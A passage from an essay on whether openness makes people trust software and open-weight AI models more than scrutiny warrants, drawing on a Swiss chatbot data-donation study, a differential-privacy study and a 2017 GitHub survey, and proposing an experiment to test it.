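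In *Trust by Context, Not by Design*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) had 205 people in Switzerland question a chatbot about upcoming ballot initiatives. The chatbot ran on Apertus, an open-source model from two Swiss public universities. Afterwards, they decided whether to donate their anonymised conversations to help train an open-source model. Some first saw a label, laid out like a nutrition label, that showed where the data came from and how the project would protect it. Some got a dashboard for restricting how researchers could use their data.

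Neither made a detectable difference, because 91.7 percent of the participants donated anyway. The dashboard made people feel more in control but no more willing to give. Wildemann and Ambach attribute the high rate to the project's perceived public benefit and to trust in the institutions behind it. Everyone used the same open model, so the experiment can't show whether people would have trusted a closed one less. Donating a conversation is also not the same as believing that a chatbot is honest. Still, the result suggests that the institution behind a model may matter more to people than its technical details.

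Specialists also rely on more than open code. *I inherently just trust that it works* (Song, Sarathy and colleagues, 2024) studied how 17 data analysts used open-source software for differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to published statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. The analysts' trust came partly from the open code, but also from things that don't require anyone to have checked the mathematics: clear documentation, ease of use and the backing of known institutions.

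Openness has had a good reputation among programmers. The *Summary Analysis of the 2017 GitHub Open Source Survey* (2017) reports that, three years after Heartbleed, 59 percent of about 4,500 respondents said open-source software was generally more secure than closed software, 34 percent said it was about the same and 7 percent said it was less secure. Opinion was less favorable on stability, with only 31 percent saying open-source software was better and 19 percent saying it was worse.

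The difference may arise because people notice for themselves when a program crashes but mostly have to trust that it is secure. If so, the respondents gave openness more credit where they were least able to check. The 59 percent might still be right, but the research on Linus's law is too mixed to justify much confidence in a general ranking, and Anderson's theorem supports the 34 percent.

The best hint that transparency can make people too trusting comes from privacy research. Song and colleagues describe work by Xiong in which explanations of differential privacy made people more willing to share their data, despite understanding the explanations poorly. The explanations might have been true and the protection excellent, but an explanation of a bad scheme would presumably also have reassured people who couldn't follow it.

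None of these surveys and experiments measures whether people trust open-weight models more than the scrutiny of them warrants. Researchers could test this fairly easily by describing the same model to three groups and asking how likely it is to have a hidden flaw. They would tell one group only that the weights are public, another only that an independent team audited the model and found nothing, and the third neither. On the illustrative figures, someone who starts at 20 percent should drop to about 18 percent after learning that the weights are public and nobody has reported a problem, and to about 14 percent after learning of the audit. If the first group were as reassured as the second, people would be giving open models credit for audits that may never have happened.
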